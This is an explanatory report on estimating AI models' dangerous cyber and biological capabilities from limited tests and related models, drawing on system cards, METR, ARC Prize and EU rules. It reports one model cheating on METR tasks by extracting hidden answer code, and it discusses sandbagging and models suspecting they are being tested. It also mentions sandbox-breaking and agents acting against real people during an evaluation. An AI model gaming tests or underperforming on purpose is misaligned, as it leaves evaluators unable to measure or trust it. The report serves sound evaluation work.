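# Estimating a new AI model's dangerous capabilities from few tests and from related models

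## What has to be estimated, and why the tests run short

An AI model's dangerous capabilities are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. Developers, government institutes and independent research groups test new models for these abilities, usually before release, and developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs and who may use it. Testing is seldom complete when these decisions have to be made. Evaluators may have run only a few of the relevant tests on the new model but many on older models, some of them closely related to it. They can fill part of the gap using results from the older models, provided they are clear about what they are estimating.

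### Thresholds, targets and references

A decision usually depends on a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a threshold for cyberattacks called Critical. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could substitute for the experts whose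 scarcity limits the development of new ones.

None of these definitions contains a test score, so somebody has to judge which results would amount to replacing a rare expert, and outsiders cannot always tell how they do so. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision to place Mythos 5.2, its November 2026 model, below CB-2, but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. A score predicted from related models is of little use until someone has decided which scores would cross it.

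The target model is the new model whose capability evaluators want to estimate. A reference model is a well-tested model whose results help them do so. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, Opus 5.5 was the target model and Mythos 5.1 was a reference model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 places it below CB-2 partly because its results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, which the company had placed below CB-2 three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 also failed to improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

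Applying conclusions about Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5.5 requires a transfer assumption, a claim that a relation seen in the reference models also holds for the target. Here the claim is roughly that a model with similar scores and similar failures is similarly unable to replace a scarce expert. That seems plausible for two models from one developer, three weeks apart (the EU has a formal test for when models are similar enough to argue this way). But Anthropic held its judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and that uncertainty carries over to Opus 5.5 except where direct tests of Opus 5.5 reduce it.

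The aim is to estimate what a model could do, whether or not it would do it. A chatbot that declines to explain an attack may still know how the attack works. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for dangerous-capability tests, therefore scores hazardous knowledge separately from resistance to manipulative prompting, and notes that a model which refuses most requests may still give usable help in the few it answers. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). One developer's safety framework promises to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools to overcome refusals and avoid underestimating the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives that framework 50% on elicitation because the developer neither showed that its effort was thorough enough nor related it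 to the effort a real attacker might make.

### Why a new model has so few results

Automated question sets take little effort to run on any model, but the tests closest to a threshold like CB-2 involve people. Anthropic's trial of Mythos 5.2 had two scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements, each with 16 participants who had up to 16 hours. That is up to 512 hours of participants' time for one model, before any grading. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Trials like this provide rich evidence, but few organisations could run them for every release.

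Developers also release models faster than evaluators can build such tests. Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 in November. If an evaluator had started building a test on the day Mythos 5.1 came out, and the work took two months, the test would have been ready more than a month after Opus 5.5 came out.

Older tests also become saturated, meaning that the strongest models all score near the maximum and the tests no longer separate them. This can happen quickly. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that the success rate of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% by November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench,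 a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in its training data. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A new test avoids saturation, but older models have no results on it until someone runs them, as OpenAI did with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

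A test can lose much of its use before any model gets a perfect score. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from an Anthropic test in which models try to rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. A later model could improve on Mythos 5.2's score by only about ten percentage points.

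Evaluators outside the company have even less time and access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot write new tests, adapt old ones, build the software a model needs for long tasks or rerun what failed, so elicitation stays shallow and evaluators miss real abilities. Many evaluators can also only send queries and read the answers, and cannot fine-tune the model or examine its internals.

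Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will work inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the first assessments cover alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and safeguards, so they may add few capability results.

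Evaluators can also lack access for reasons unrelated to the model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in September 2026 that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The US government had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until American authorities had cleared them. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the reversal of that policy in October. AISI then helped test Mythos 5.2 before its release. An evaluator in that position may have results for a model but none for its predecessor. AISI had also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of them took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published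 on 1 October, announced that most evaluation work could resume.

### An estimate and a bound

Suppose a new model, T, has solved 28 of 40 short cyber tasks but has not taken a costly set of long attack exercises. The threshold for requiring stronger safeguards is success in 50% of the long exercises. Three other hypothetical models, A, B and C, have taken both sets.

An evaluator might ask how capable T is. The answer is an estimate, a most plausible value with some range around it. Or the evaluator might ask whether T could be above the threshold, and then the answer has to be a bound, a level that T's ability very probably does not exceed. The short tasks are enough to show how the answers can come apart. T solved 70% of them, so 70% is the natural estimate of its success rate on tasks of that kind. The standard error, if the tasks are a fair sample and independent of one another, is

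√(0.7 × 0.3 / 40) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval (by Wilson's method, which behaves well in small samples) runs from roughly 55% to 82%. Suppose for a moment that the threshold sat at 80% on these short tasks. The estimate would put T ten points below it. The interval would still include 80%, so the evaluator would have to report that T is probably below the threshold and that the test cannot rule out the opposite.

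To estimate a capability, an evaluator wants representative tasks and a method whose errors cancel out. To put a bound on it, the evaluator instead has to know how hard people tried to get a high score and how large the method's worst errors have been.

OpenAI made both kinds of claim about Astra. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of preliminary tests, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the stricter controls. By 1 September it had more direct evidence. In expert-led tests, Astra had built a chain of attacks that took over a computer when its browser opened a file, and had gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI now judged that Astra met the threshold. The weaker claim was worth acting on during the 25 days before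 OpenAI made the stronger one, because it takes much less evidence to undermine an upper bound on a model's ability than to establish that the model has the ability.

### Why a score is a lower bound

Upper bounds on a model's ability are hard to get from tests alone. Let s(e) be the model's true success rate under elicitation method e. The ability that matters for safety is the highest s(e) across all the methods an attacker could use. Evaluators try only a few of these methods, so the highest s(e) among the ones they try is a lower bound on that ability. Trying another method can raise this bound but cannot reduce it.

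The gap can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites Apollo Research's observation that models that fail without tools often succeed with a better set-up. It also cites work by METR, a research group that tests models on long tasks, in which elicitation mattered much more on certain tasks than the change from one model version to the next. If that holds widely, a new model with a poor set-up could score below an older, weaker model with a good one.

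A model might also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voicing suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. This makes a low score somewhat less reassuring, though it is not evidence that either model held back.

Luck and contamination, by contrast, can make a score overstate what a model can do on new problems, because the model may guess right or remember a published solution. Setting those cases aside, T can do the 28 tasks it solved, but it might also solve some of the 12 it failed with a different set-up. The 82% at the top of the interval is therefore not an upper bound on T's ability, because the interval accounts for chance variation in a 40-task test but not for what better elicitation might add.

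### Within the range of the references, and beyond it

Predictions from reference models are safest when the target model falls within their range. Suppose a long exercise consists of five steps in a row, each as hard as a short task, and success at one step does not affect the next. A model that solves a share x of the short tasks then completes a share x⁵ of the long exercises. Two reference models that solve 70% and 80% of the short tasks would complete about 17% and 33% of the long exercises. An evaluator who knows only these results might draw a straight line through them.

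| Target's share of short tasks | Straight-line prediction for long exercises | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (between the references) | 25% | 24% |
| 90% (beyond the references) | 49% | 59% |

The line is off by one point between the references and by ten points beyond them. There, the prediction falls just under a 50% threshold that the model has passed. With only two references, the evaluator could not have told from the data that the curve bends.

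Opus 5.5 was close to its reference model, Mythos 5.1, though it matched or exceeded it on every cyber evaluation Anthropic reported. Astra, by contrast, was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, one level lower, so it had no test results from an earlier model of its own at the Critical level to compare with Astra's. I expect this to be common, since the models that most need an estimate tend to be the strongest yet.

 

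A target model can also fall outside the range of the reference models in ways that its score does not reveal. A model with a new training method, or one that works with unfamiliar tools, may score between the references on short tasks but perform quite differently from them on long ones. Item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of test items, can place all the models on one scale, but it cannot supply observations where there are none.

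For the invented model T, an evaluator would therefore look first at how A, B and C did on the short tasks. If the weakest of them solved 20 and the strongest 33, T's score of 28 falls within their range. If the strongest solved only 25, any prediction for T depends on the shape of a curve beyond its last known point. The range of results on the long exercises matters too. If none of the three models has succeeded in at least half of them, a prediction that T would cross the threshold is a prediction of a result that no reference model has yet achieved.

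## Choosing reference models and making their results comparable

The invented model T came with three reference models already chosen. For a real model, evaluators have to choose references from dozens of candidates, most of which resemble the target in only some respects. They also have to check that the scores are comparable, because two models can get the same score on very different tests.

### What makes a good reference

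The most useful thing a reference model can share with the new model is a base model, the network produced by the first and largest stage of training. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions, use tools or refuse requests. Most of a model's factual knowledge probably comes from the first stage, so a shared base model is especially useful when the ability being tested depends on knowledge, such as troubleshooting a laboratory protocol. Later training matters more for long chains of action such as a cyberattack, so a reference model trained on similar tasks by similar methods may be more informative for these than one with the same base model.

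Size and release date are rougher guides. Larger models tend to hold more rare facts, and newer models tend to perform better than older ones of the same size. A small recent model can therefore match a large old one on short questions and still differ from it on other tests. Having the same developer matters mainly as a proxy for things outsiders cannot see, such as the training data.

Evaluators would also like some references weaker than the target and some stronger, so that they need not predict beyond the known range.

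### What carries over from each kind of relative

The most closely related model is another version of the same model with different fine-tuning. Knowledge should carry over almost entirely, since a short round of fine-tuning changes little of what the base model learned. Refusals and skills that the fine-tuning was meant to teach may not carry over. METR (2026) had access to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the final one and a "railfree" one, presumably without some of the restrictions that cause refusals. Such a pair is useful because any difference between the two versions' results is likely to come from the restrictions.

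A distilled model is a smaller model that a developer trains on the outputs of a larger one. It usually picks up the larger model's way of answering and much of its performance on the kinds of question those outputs cover. It is more likely to lose rare facts and reliability over long tasks. Success rates on single steps multiply, as in the five-step exercises described earlier, so a small gap grows over many steps. If the large model gets each step right 95% of the time and the small one 90%, they complete 36% and 12% of 20-step tasks. The small model's results are therefore little more than a lower bound for the large one on long attacks. The large model's results are a plausible upper bound for the small one, unless the developer has since trained the small one on something else.

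A successor usually inherits much of its predecessor's training data and methods, and its strengths and weaknesses tend to follow the same pattern, except in whatever the developer set out to improve. METR had judged that incremental improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose risks from automating AI research or from models copying themselves outside human control. It later concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was such an improvement, with no changes that mattered for risk in its architecture, training incentives or affordances (what it has access to and can act on). METR also tested the model directly and found the result was on trend. But some successors are more than incremental, as Astra was after GPT-5.6 Sol.

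Evaluators usually know least about how a rival developer's model was trained, and its particular strengths are the least likely to carry over to the new model. Broad relations between tests may still hold, for example that models that solve most short cyber tasks also start to complete long ones. If that relation appears in models from several developers, it is less likely to be a quirk of one company's training. This is a reason to include rivals' models even when closer relatives exist, provided someone has tested them under the same conditions.

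### Shared mechanism

Toxicologists have a similar problem because they cannot test every chemical for every effect. They predict an untested chemical's effects from similar chemicals that have been tested, a method called read-across. *Guidance on the use of read‐across for chemical safety assessment* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Food Safety Authority, sets out seven steps. The assessor states the question and how much uncertainty the decision can tolerate, describes the target chemical, searches for similar ones, evaluates each of them, fills the gap in the target's data, assesses the uncertainty and reports the result. All the evidence on the target and the similar chemicals goes into one table, which makes missing data easy to see.

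Structural resemblance is not enough to predict one chemical's toxicity from another's, because moving one small group of atoms to another position in a molecule can change its effects on the body. Toxicologists call an abrupt change of this kind an activity cliff. So they also have to argue that the chemicals share a mechanism, meaning that the body absorbs them, breaks them down and reacts to them in the same way. According to the Nordic Council of Ministers (2025), the OECD considers prediction from one or a few closely related chemicals useful in its guidance when they share a known mode of action with the target chemical.

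The European authorities differ on whether a shared mechanism could be enough without structural similarity. The EU's chemicals agency, ECHA, judges companies' submissions using its *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)*, which requires structural similarity. Bennekou and colleagues say that chemicals without it might still be similar enough if they share a metabolic pathway or a mode of action.

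Two AI models would resemble each other if they had the same base model, similar training and similar scores. To show that they also share a mechanism, an evaluator would have to argue that both succeed and fail for the same reasons, and that those reasons also determine how they would do on the dangerous task. Suppose a reference model fails long attack exercises because it loses track of which machines it has already entered. If the target's transcripts show the same lapses on shorter exercises, the reference model's failures are a fair guide to how the target would do on long ones. But if the developer has given the target a better memory, those failures are a poor guide even when the two models' scores are close.

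Anthropic's judgment on Opus 5.5 had both parts, since it rested on similar failures as well as similar scores. METR's check for changes in architecture, incentives and affordances was also closer to an argument about mechanism than to a comparison of scores. Mechanisms are harder for evaluators to establish than for toxicologists, who can often test a proposed mechanism in cells, because it is seldom clear which part of a model's training produced a skill. Evaluators can still compare which individual tasks two models solve, read the transcripts of their failures, and take the same tool away from both to see whether they lose the same abilities.

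*Mechanistic read-across comes of age* (Hartung and Rovida, 2025) distinguishes predictions from a single well-justified relative from predictions that follow a trend across a group. Using Mythos 5.1 to judge Opus 5.5 is the first kind, and it depends heavily on the argument about mechanism. A trend line fitted to 15 models from five developers depends less on any one model, but the target has to belong to the group.

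Bennekou and colleagues also expect stronger justification for a claim that a chemical is harmless than for a claim that it is hazardous, because wrongly calling it hazardous is the safer mistake. A claim that a model is below a danger threshold should likewise need stronger justification than a claim that it is above. One of their options for filling a data gap is to assume the worst case among related chemicals. An evaluator could similarly give the target model the highest score of any plausible reference model, but this is cautious only if the target is no more capable than the strongest reference.

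### How much weaker models' results helped in one study

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (September 2026) measured how much the results of weaker models improve predictions about stronger ones. They used 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Some datasets contained subtly bad behaviour and others were harmless. A forecaster estimated how likely training a particular model on a particular dataset was to make one kind of misbehaviour clearly more common. The researchers measured the outcome with 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of misbehaviour.

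The final test used the five strongest models and nine datasets, all held back until then, so the forecasters had to predict how stronger models would behave on unfamiliar data. Misbehaviour rose in 95 of the 426 cases.

The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher number to a randomly chosen case in which misbehaviour rose than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a forecaster can have a high AUROC even if all its probabilities are far too high.

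Forecasts by three leading language models scored between 0.57 and 0.64 when the models were given a sample of the training data and a description of the target. The scores rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when the models were also given information on how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset. Information on a single weaker model provided most of this gain. Each additional weaker model helped less, and the forecasts became slightly worse with more than about seven.

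This suggests choosing a few good reference models over collecting many, at least when a language model or a person reads the results and makes a judgment. A statistical method that estimates a trend may well need more.

Some of the gain may have had little to do with the particular dataset. A forecast based only on how often each kind of misbehaviour appeared in the training cases scored 0.713, not far below the forecasters with reference results. But this forecast is the same for every dataset, so it cannot be used to identify which dataset is most likely to cause a given misbehaviour.

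Tests on weak models also favored the wrong method. Chen and colleagues built their own forecaster, which combined several signals using logistic regression, a simple statistical model. On new datasets with weaker models, more flexible methods did better, with AUROCs of up to 0.95 against 0.92 for logistic regression. On the stronger models, logistic regression did better, with 0.79 against 0.74 to 0.77.

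The study is also relevant to fine-tuned versions. The dataset accounted for about 33% of the variation in outcomes and the model for 19%. Another 40% came from noise and from effects specific to one combination of model and dataset. Evaluators should therefore be careful about assuming that a dataset will affect one model the way it affected another.

These results concern models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. Capabilities may carry over better from weaker models to stronger ones, since models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at related ones, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

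### One model, two harnesses

A well-chosen reference model is of little use if its score came from a different kind of test. The harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test, can change a score a lot. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for Astra in one harness and 99.9% in another.

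The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down in that harness. The Provider Adapter harness also let it keep its private reasoning between requests, and condensed the conversation when it grew long. The two best scores came from different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness. At the "none" setting, it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness.

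OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time, and had dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra showed an effect in the same direction. For an evaluator, this is something like an activity cliff, because changing two memory settings made a large difference to the score.

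According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread after Astra's launch gave Astra 99.9% and Sol 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and when both models use that harness, the gap shrinks from 92 points to 55. That is still a very large jump for a successor, but the difference in harness accounts for the other 37 points.

No fixed correction would have made the scores comparable. The new settings roughly tripled Sol's score, but tripling Astra's 62.7% would give 188%, which is impossible. Finding out how Sol would do in the Provider Adapter harness requires running it there.

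Evaluators can match models by giving them all the same harness or by giving each one the harness that suits it best. To apply a relation found in the reference models to the target, an evaluator needs the target's score in the harness the references used, but to bound what an attacker could do, the evaluator needs its score in the best harness available. A comparison in a poor harness can be fair and still understate the danger, because a capable attacker would use a better one, for example by turning on the memory settings.

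### Tools, budgets and attempts

An evaluator should not compare results that a model achieved with tools to those of a reference model that had none. ARC Prize, for example, also ran Astra with a sandbox where it could execute code, and Astra wrote its own map readers, planners and search programs for the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

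Effort settings are a poor measure of the computing budget. In the Standard harness, Astra's run at medium effort cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%, while its run at maximum effort cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%. Giving models the same effort setting would therefore not have equalized their spending. It is safer to record the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and the cost along with the setting.

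Developers also give their models different numbers of attempts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight developers reported about tests of their 2025 models. On some cyber tests, OpenAI counted a task as solved if GPT-5 succeeded in any of 12 attempts. Google DeepMind reported between 10 and 50 attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The institute listed elicitation as "Not Mentioned" for five of the eight developers.

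Suppose the invented model T had one attempt at each of its 40 short tasks and solved 28, while the invented reference model C had three attempts at each and solved 33 at least once. C looks five tasks stronger. But its logs show that it solved 24 tasks in all three attempts, 6 in two, 3 in one and 7 in none. Its success rate on a single attempt is therefore

(24 × 3 + 6 × 2 + 3 × 1) / (40 × 3) = 87 / 120 = 72.5%,

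which corresponds to 29 tasks out of 40. C's lead over T shrinks to one task, well within the chance error of a 40-task test.

The evaluator cannot make the opposite correction and calculate T's three-attempt score from its single attempts. If T had a 70% chance of solving every task at every attempt, it would solve about 97% of the tasks within three attempts (1 − 0.3³). If it always solved the same 28 tasks and always failed the other 12, it would still solve only 70%. The evaluator would have to run T twice more on each task to measure its three-attempt score.

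### Refusals, leaks and scoring rules

Counting refusals as failures underestimates a model's ability, but leaving out the refused tasks can also mislead. A model may refuse the tasks that look most dangerous, and if those are also the hardest, its results on the remaining tasks make it look too strong. Where possible, evaluators should test versions of both the new model and the reference model that do not refuse. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, would also make the comparison unreliable, and may do so without visibly refusing any task.

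Leaked test items tend to favour the newer model, because its training data usually extend further past the test's release. To avoid this, evaluators can rescore every model using only items published after the newest model's training cutoff, but the scores are then less certain because fewer items remain.

The scoring rule can matter as much as any other part of the set-up, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

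METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the cheating attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but this left no data for several informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

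Sol's place among the references also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11-hour result roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, Sol would look stronger than both, but only because the evaluator had applied a more lenient rule to it than to them.

The best rule for scoring cheating depends on the capability being tested. If evaluators want to know whether a model can do software research, treating cheating as failure makes sense, because the model did not do the work. If they are worried about cyberattacks, extracting hidden code is close to the skill they are testing for, and discarding it would lose evidence. They have to apply the same rule to the reference models, which may mean going back through old transcripts. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect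 how often a model cheats, so two models need the same instructions before their rates of cheating are comparable.

Evaluators can correct some of these mismatches later if the testers recorded enough detail. For every target and reference result, evaluators need the following.

| Condition | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, fine-tuning and active safeguards | Evaluators treat two versions with one name as the same model |
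| Harness | Version, instructions, and what the model can remember between steps | A memory setting looks like a difference in ability |
| Tools | Every tool and the access it gives | One model gets credit for software that the other lacked |
| Attempts | Number per task and the result of each one | A best-of-three score looks like a single-attempt score |
| Computing budget | Effort setting, tokens, cost and time limit | Two runs with the same setting differ widely in spending |
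| Refusals | Which tasks the model refused and how they counted | Unwillingness looks like inability |
| Leaked items | When each item became public and when the training data end | Memory of an answer looks like skill |
| Scoring rule | Definition of success, treatment of cheating, full transcripts | Nobody can rescore old results under a new rule |

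## Arguing that a new model is no more dangerous than a tested one

Once evaluators have matched the test conditions, the simplest argument they can try is that if the reference model poses an acceptable risk and the target model is no more capable, the target should pose an acceptable risk too. Anthropic relied partly on this argument when it placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 based on its judgment about Mythos 5.1.

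The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an association of AI developers, calls such comparisons relative capability assessments. A new model can pass one if it is broadly weaker than a model that evaluators judged safe without safeguards. It can also pass if it is about as capable as a model that specific safeguards made safe and its developer gives it similar safeguards.

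### What the argument assumes

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Evaluators assessed the reference model in full and found its risk acceptable.
2. The target model scores no higher than the reference on a set of light tests, which usually means automated ones.
3. Those tests would reveal any gain in ability that matters for the risk.
4. Nothing else that affects the risk differs between the two models or their releases.

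Developers usually have a report on the reference model and a table of scores for the target model, but they seldom have comparable evidence that the tests would reveal any gain in capability, or that the two models don't differ in other ways.

The best reason to accept the argument anyway is that few organisations could run full trials on every release. The Frontier Model Forum adds that studies which simulate large parts of an attack may not be informative for every model. A team that repeats such a study on a model weaker than one it has already tested will probably learn little, and it loses weeks it could have used to test a model more capable than any tested so far. The Forum thinks a relative assessment is usually enough for models behind the frontier.

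Another argument is that if attackers can already use a stronger model under the same safeguards, a weaker new model gives them little they could not otherwise get.

All of this depends on the reference model's assessment being sound. If evaluators failed to bring out the reference's full ability and wrongly accepted it, the mistake carries over to every model they compare with it. The assessment must also have used the right threshold. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model in the spring of 2026, against an older definition of CB-2, based on whether a model could significantly help threat actors such as teams backed by experts. By the time it released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, it had adopted the definition described earlier, which concerns substituting for scarce experts.

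Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. The newer definition is probably harder to meet, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best expert. A model below the old threshold should therefore also be below the new one. Anthropic could not have reused the old judgment if it had lowered the threshold.

### When a lower score is not enough

Suppose evaluators have fully assessed the invented reference model C and judged its risk acceptable. They now want to argue that the invented model T is no more capable. On a single attempt, C solves 72.5% of the 40 short tasks and T solves 70%. The table sorts the tasks by how C did on them.

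| C's successes in three attempts | Number of tasks | Tasks T solved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 22 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 7 | 2 |

T is 2.5 percentage points behind on average. To see how uncertain that is, the evaluators can take T's result on each task (1 or 0) and subtract the share of C's attempts that succeeded. The 40 differences have a standard deviation of about 0.40, so the standard error of their average is

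0.40 / √40 ≈ 0.064.

A 95% interval for T's lead over C therefore runs from about −15 to +10 points. T scored lower, but the result is consistent with T being as much as ten points better than C on tasks of this kind.

If the evaluators are willing to tolerate a lead of 3 points, they have to bring the upper end of the interval down from 10 to 3. The distance from the average to the upper end would have to shrink from 12.5 points to 5.5. With the same average and the same spread, that takes

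40 × (12.5 / 5.5)² ≈ 207 tasks.

Showing that a new model is no better than a tested one can take far more data than a light test provides, even when the new model scores lower.

T also solved two tasks that C failed three times in a row. T may have been lucky, or it may have a skill that C lacks, and the average doesn't show which. The evaluators should read T's transcripts on those two tasks before calling T the weaker model.

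A bigger problem is that the light tests may measure the wrong thing. Anthropic ran Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws from a short description. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of them and Mythos Preview 83.1%. Anthropic also gave both models crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and asked them to write working attacks. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials and Mythos Preview in 70.8%.

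An evaluator with only the CyberGym scores would have judged the two models nearly equal. That would have done no harm here, because the reference was the stronger model. But if Opus 4.8 had been the reference and Mythos Preview the target, the evaluator would have seen a four-point gain on CyberGym and missed an eightfold increase in working attacks.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model that gains a new kind of ability, such as computer use, may need a separate assessment even if it scores lower on traditional benchmarks. The Forum gives the example of a new modality, meaning a new kind of input or output, that could help someone do biological work in a laboratory. But a longer context might need no extra testing if it doesn't let an attacker do anything new. Experts have to judge which changes need testing, because ordinary benchmark scores don't measure this difference.

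This matters more the closer the reference model is to the threshold. If it is far below, the Forum accepts modest gains without deeper testing, because even a large measurement error would not put the target model near the threshold. If it is close, a small benchmark gain could be real progress towards a dangerous ability.

### The EU's conditions

The EU has turned this argument into a formal test. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice that covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers who sign it agree to assess systemic risks, including chemical and biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model and harmful manipulation. They also send a Model Report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. Appendix 2 lets them do less for a "similarly safe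 or safer model". A model can qualify for one risk, such as biological attacks, and not for another, such as cyberattacks.

The comparison starts from a "safe reference model", which has to meet three conditions.

- The model was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The developer knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter takes this for granted with a developer's own models. For anyone else's, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters.
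- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A rival's model will rarely qualify, since few developers share that much. An older model can qualify more easily, because any model marketed before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can meet the first condition without a full assessment. The chapter's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time, and all three meet that condition by date alone. A developer still cannot use an old model that it has reason to think unacceptable, but there may be no such reason on record if nobody has examined the model closely.

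The target has to meet three conditions of its own.

- After working through how the target could cause harm, the developer foresees no materially different scenario from those it would expect with the reference.
- On up-to-date light benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities, all the target's scores are no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
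- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably foresee increasing the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

These conditions require the developer to consider scenarios and safeguards, as well as scores. But they depend heavily on what the developer knows and foresees, and a developer that tests less will know of fewer differences.

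The developer must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference. The European Commission gives no figure. An interval like T's, which reaches ten points above the reference, would be hard to square with a "negligible" margin of error. (How wide a margin should be depends on what the possible mistakes would cost.)

A developer whose model meets the conditions escapes several duties.

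| Usual duty | What the status changes |
|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluators test the model for the risk | The developer need not involve them |
| After release, outside evaluators get free access to the most capable version, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | The developer need not provide this access for the risk |
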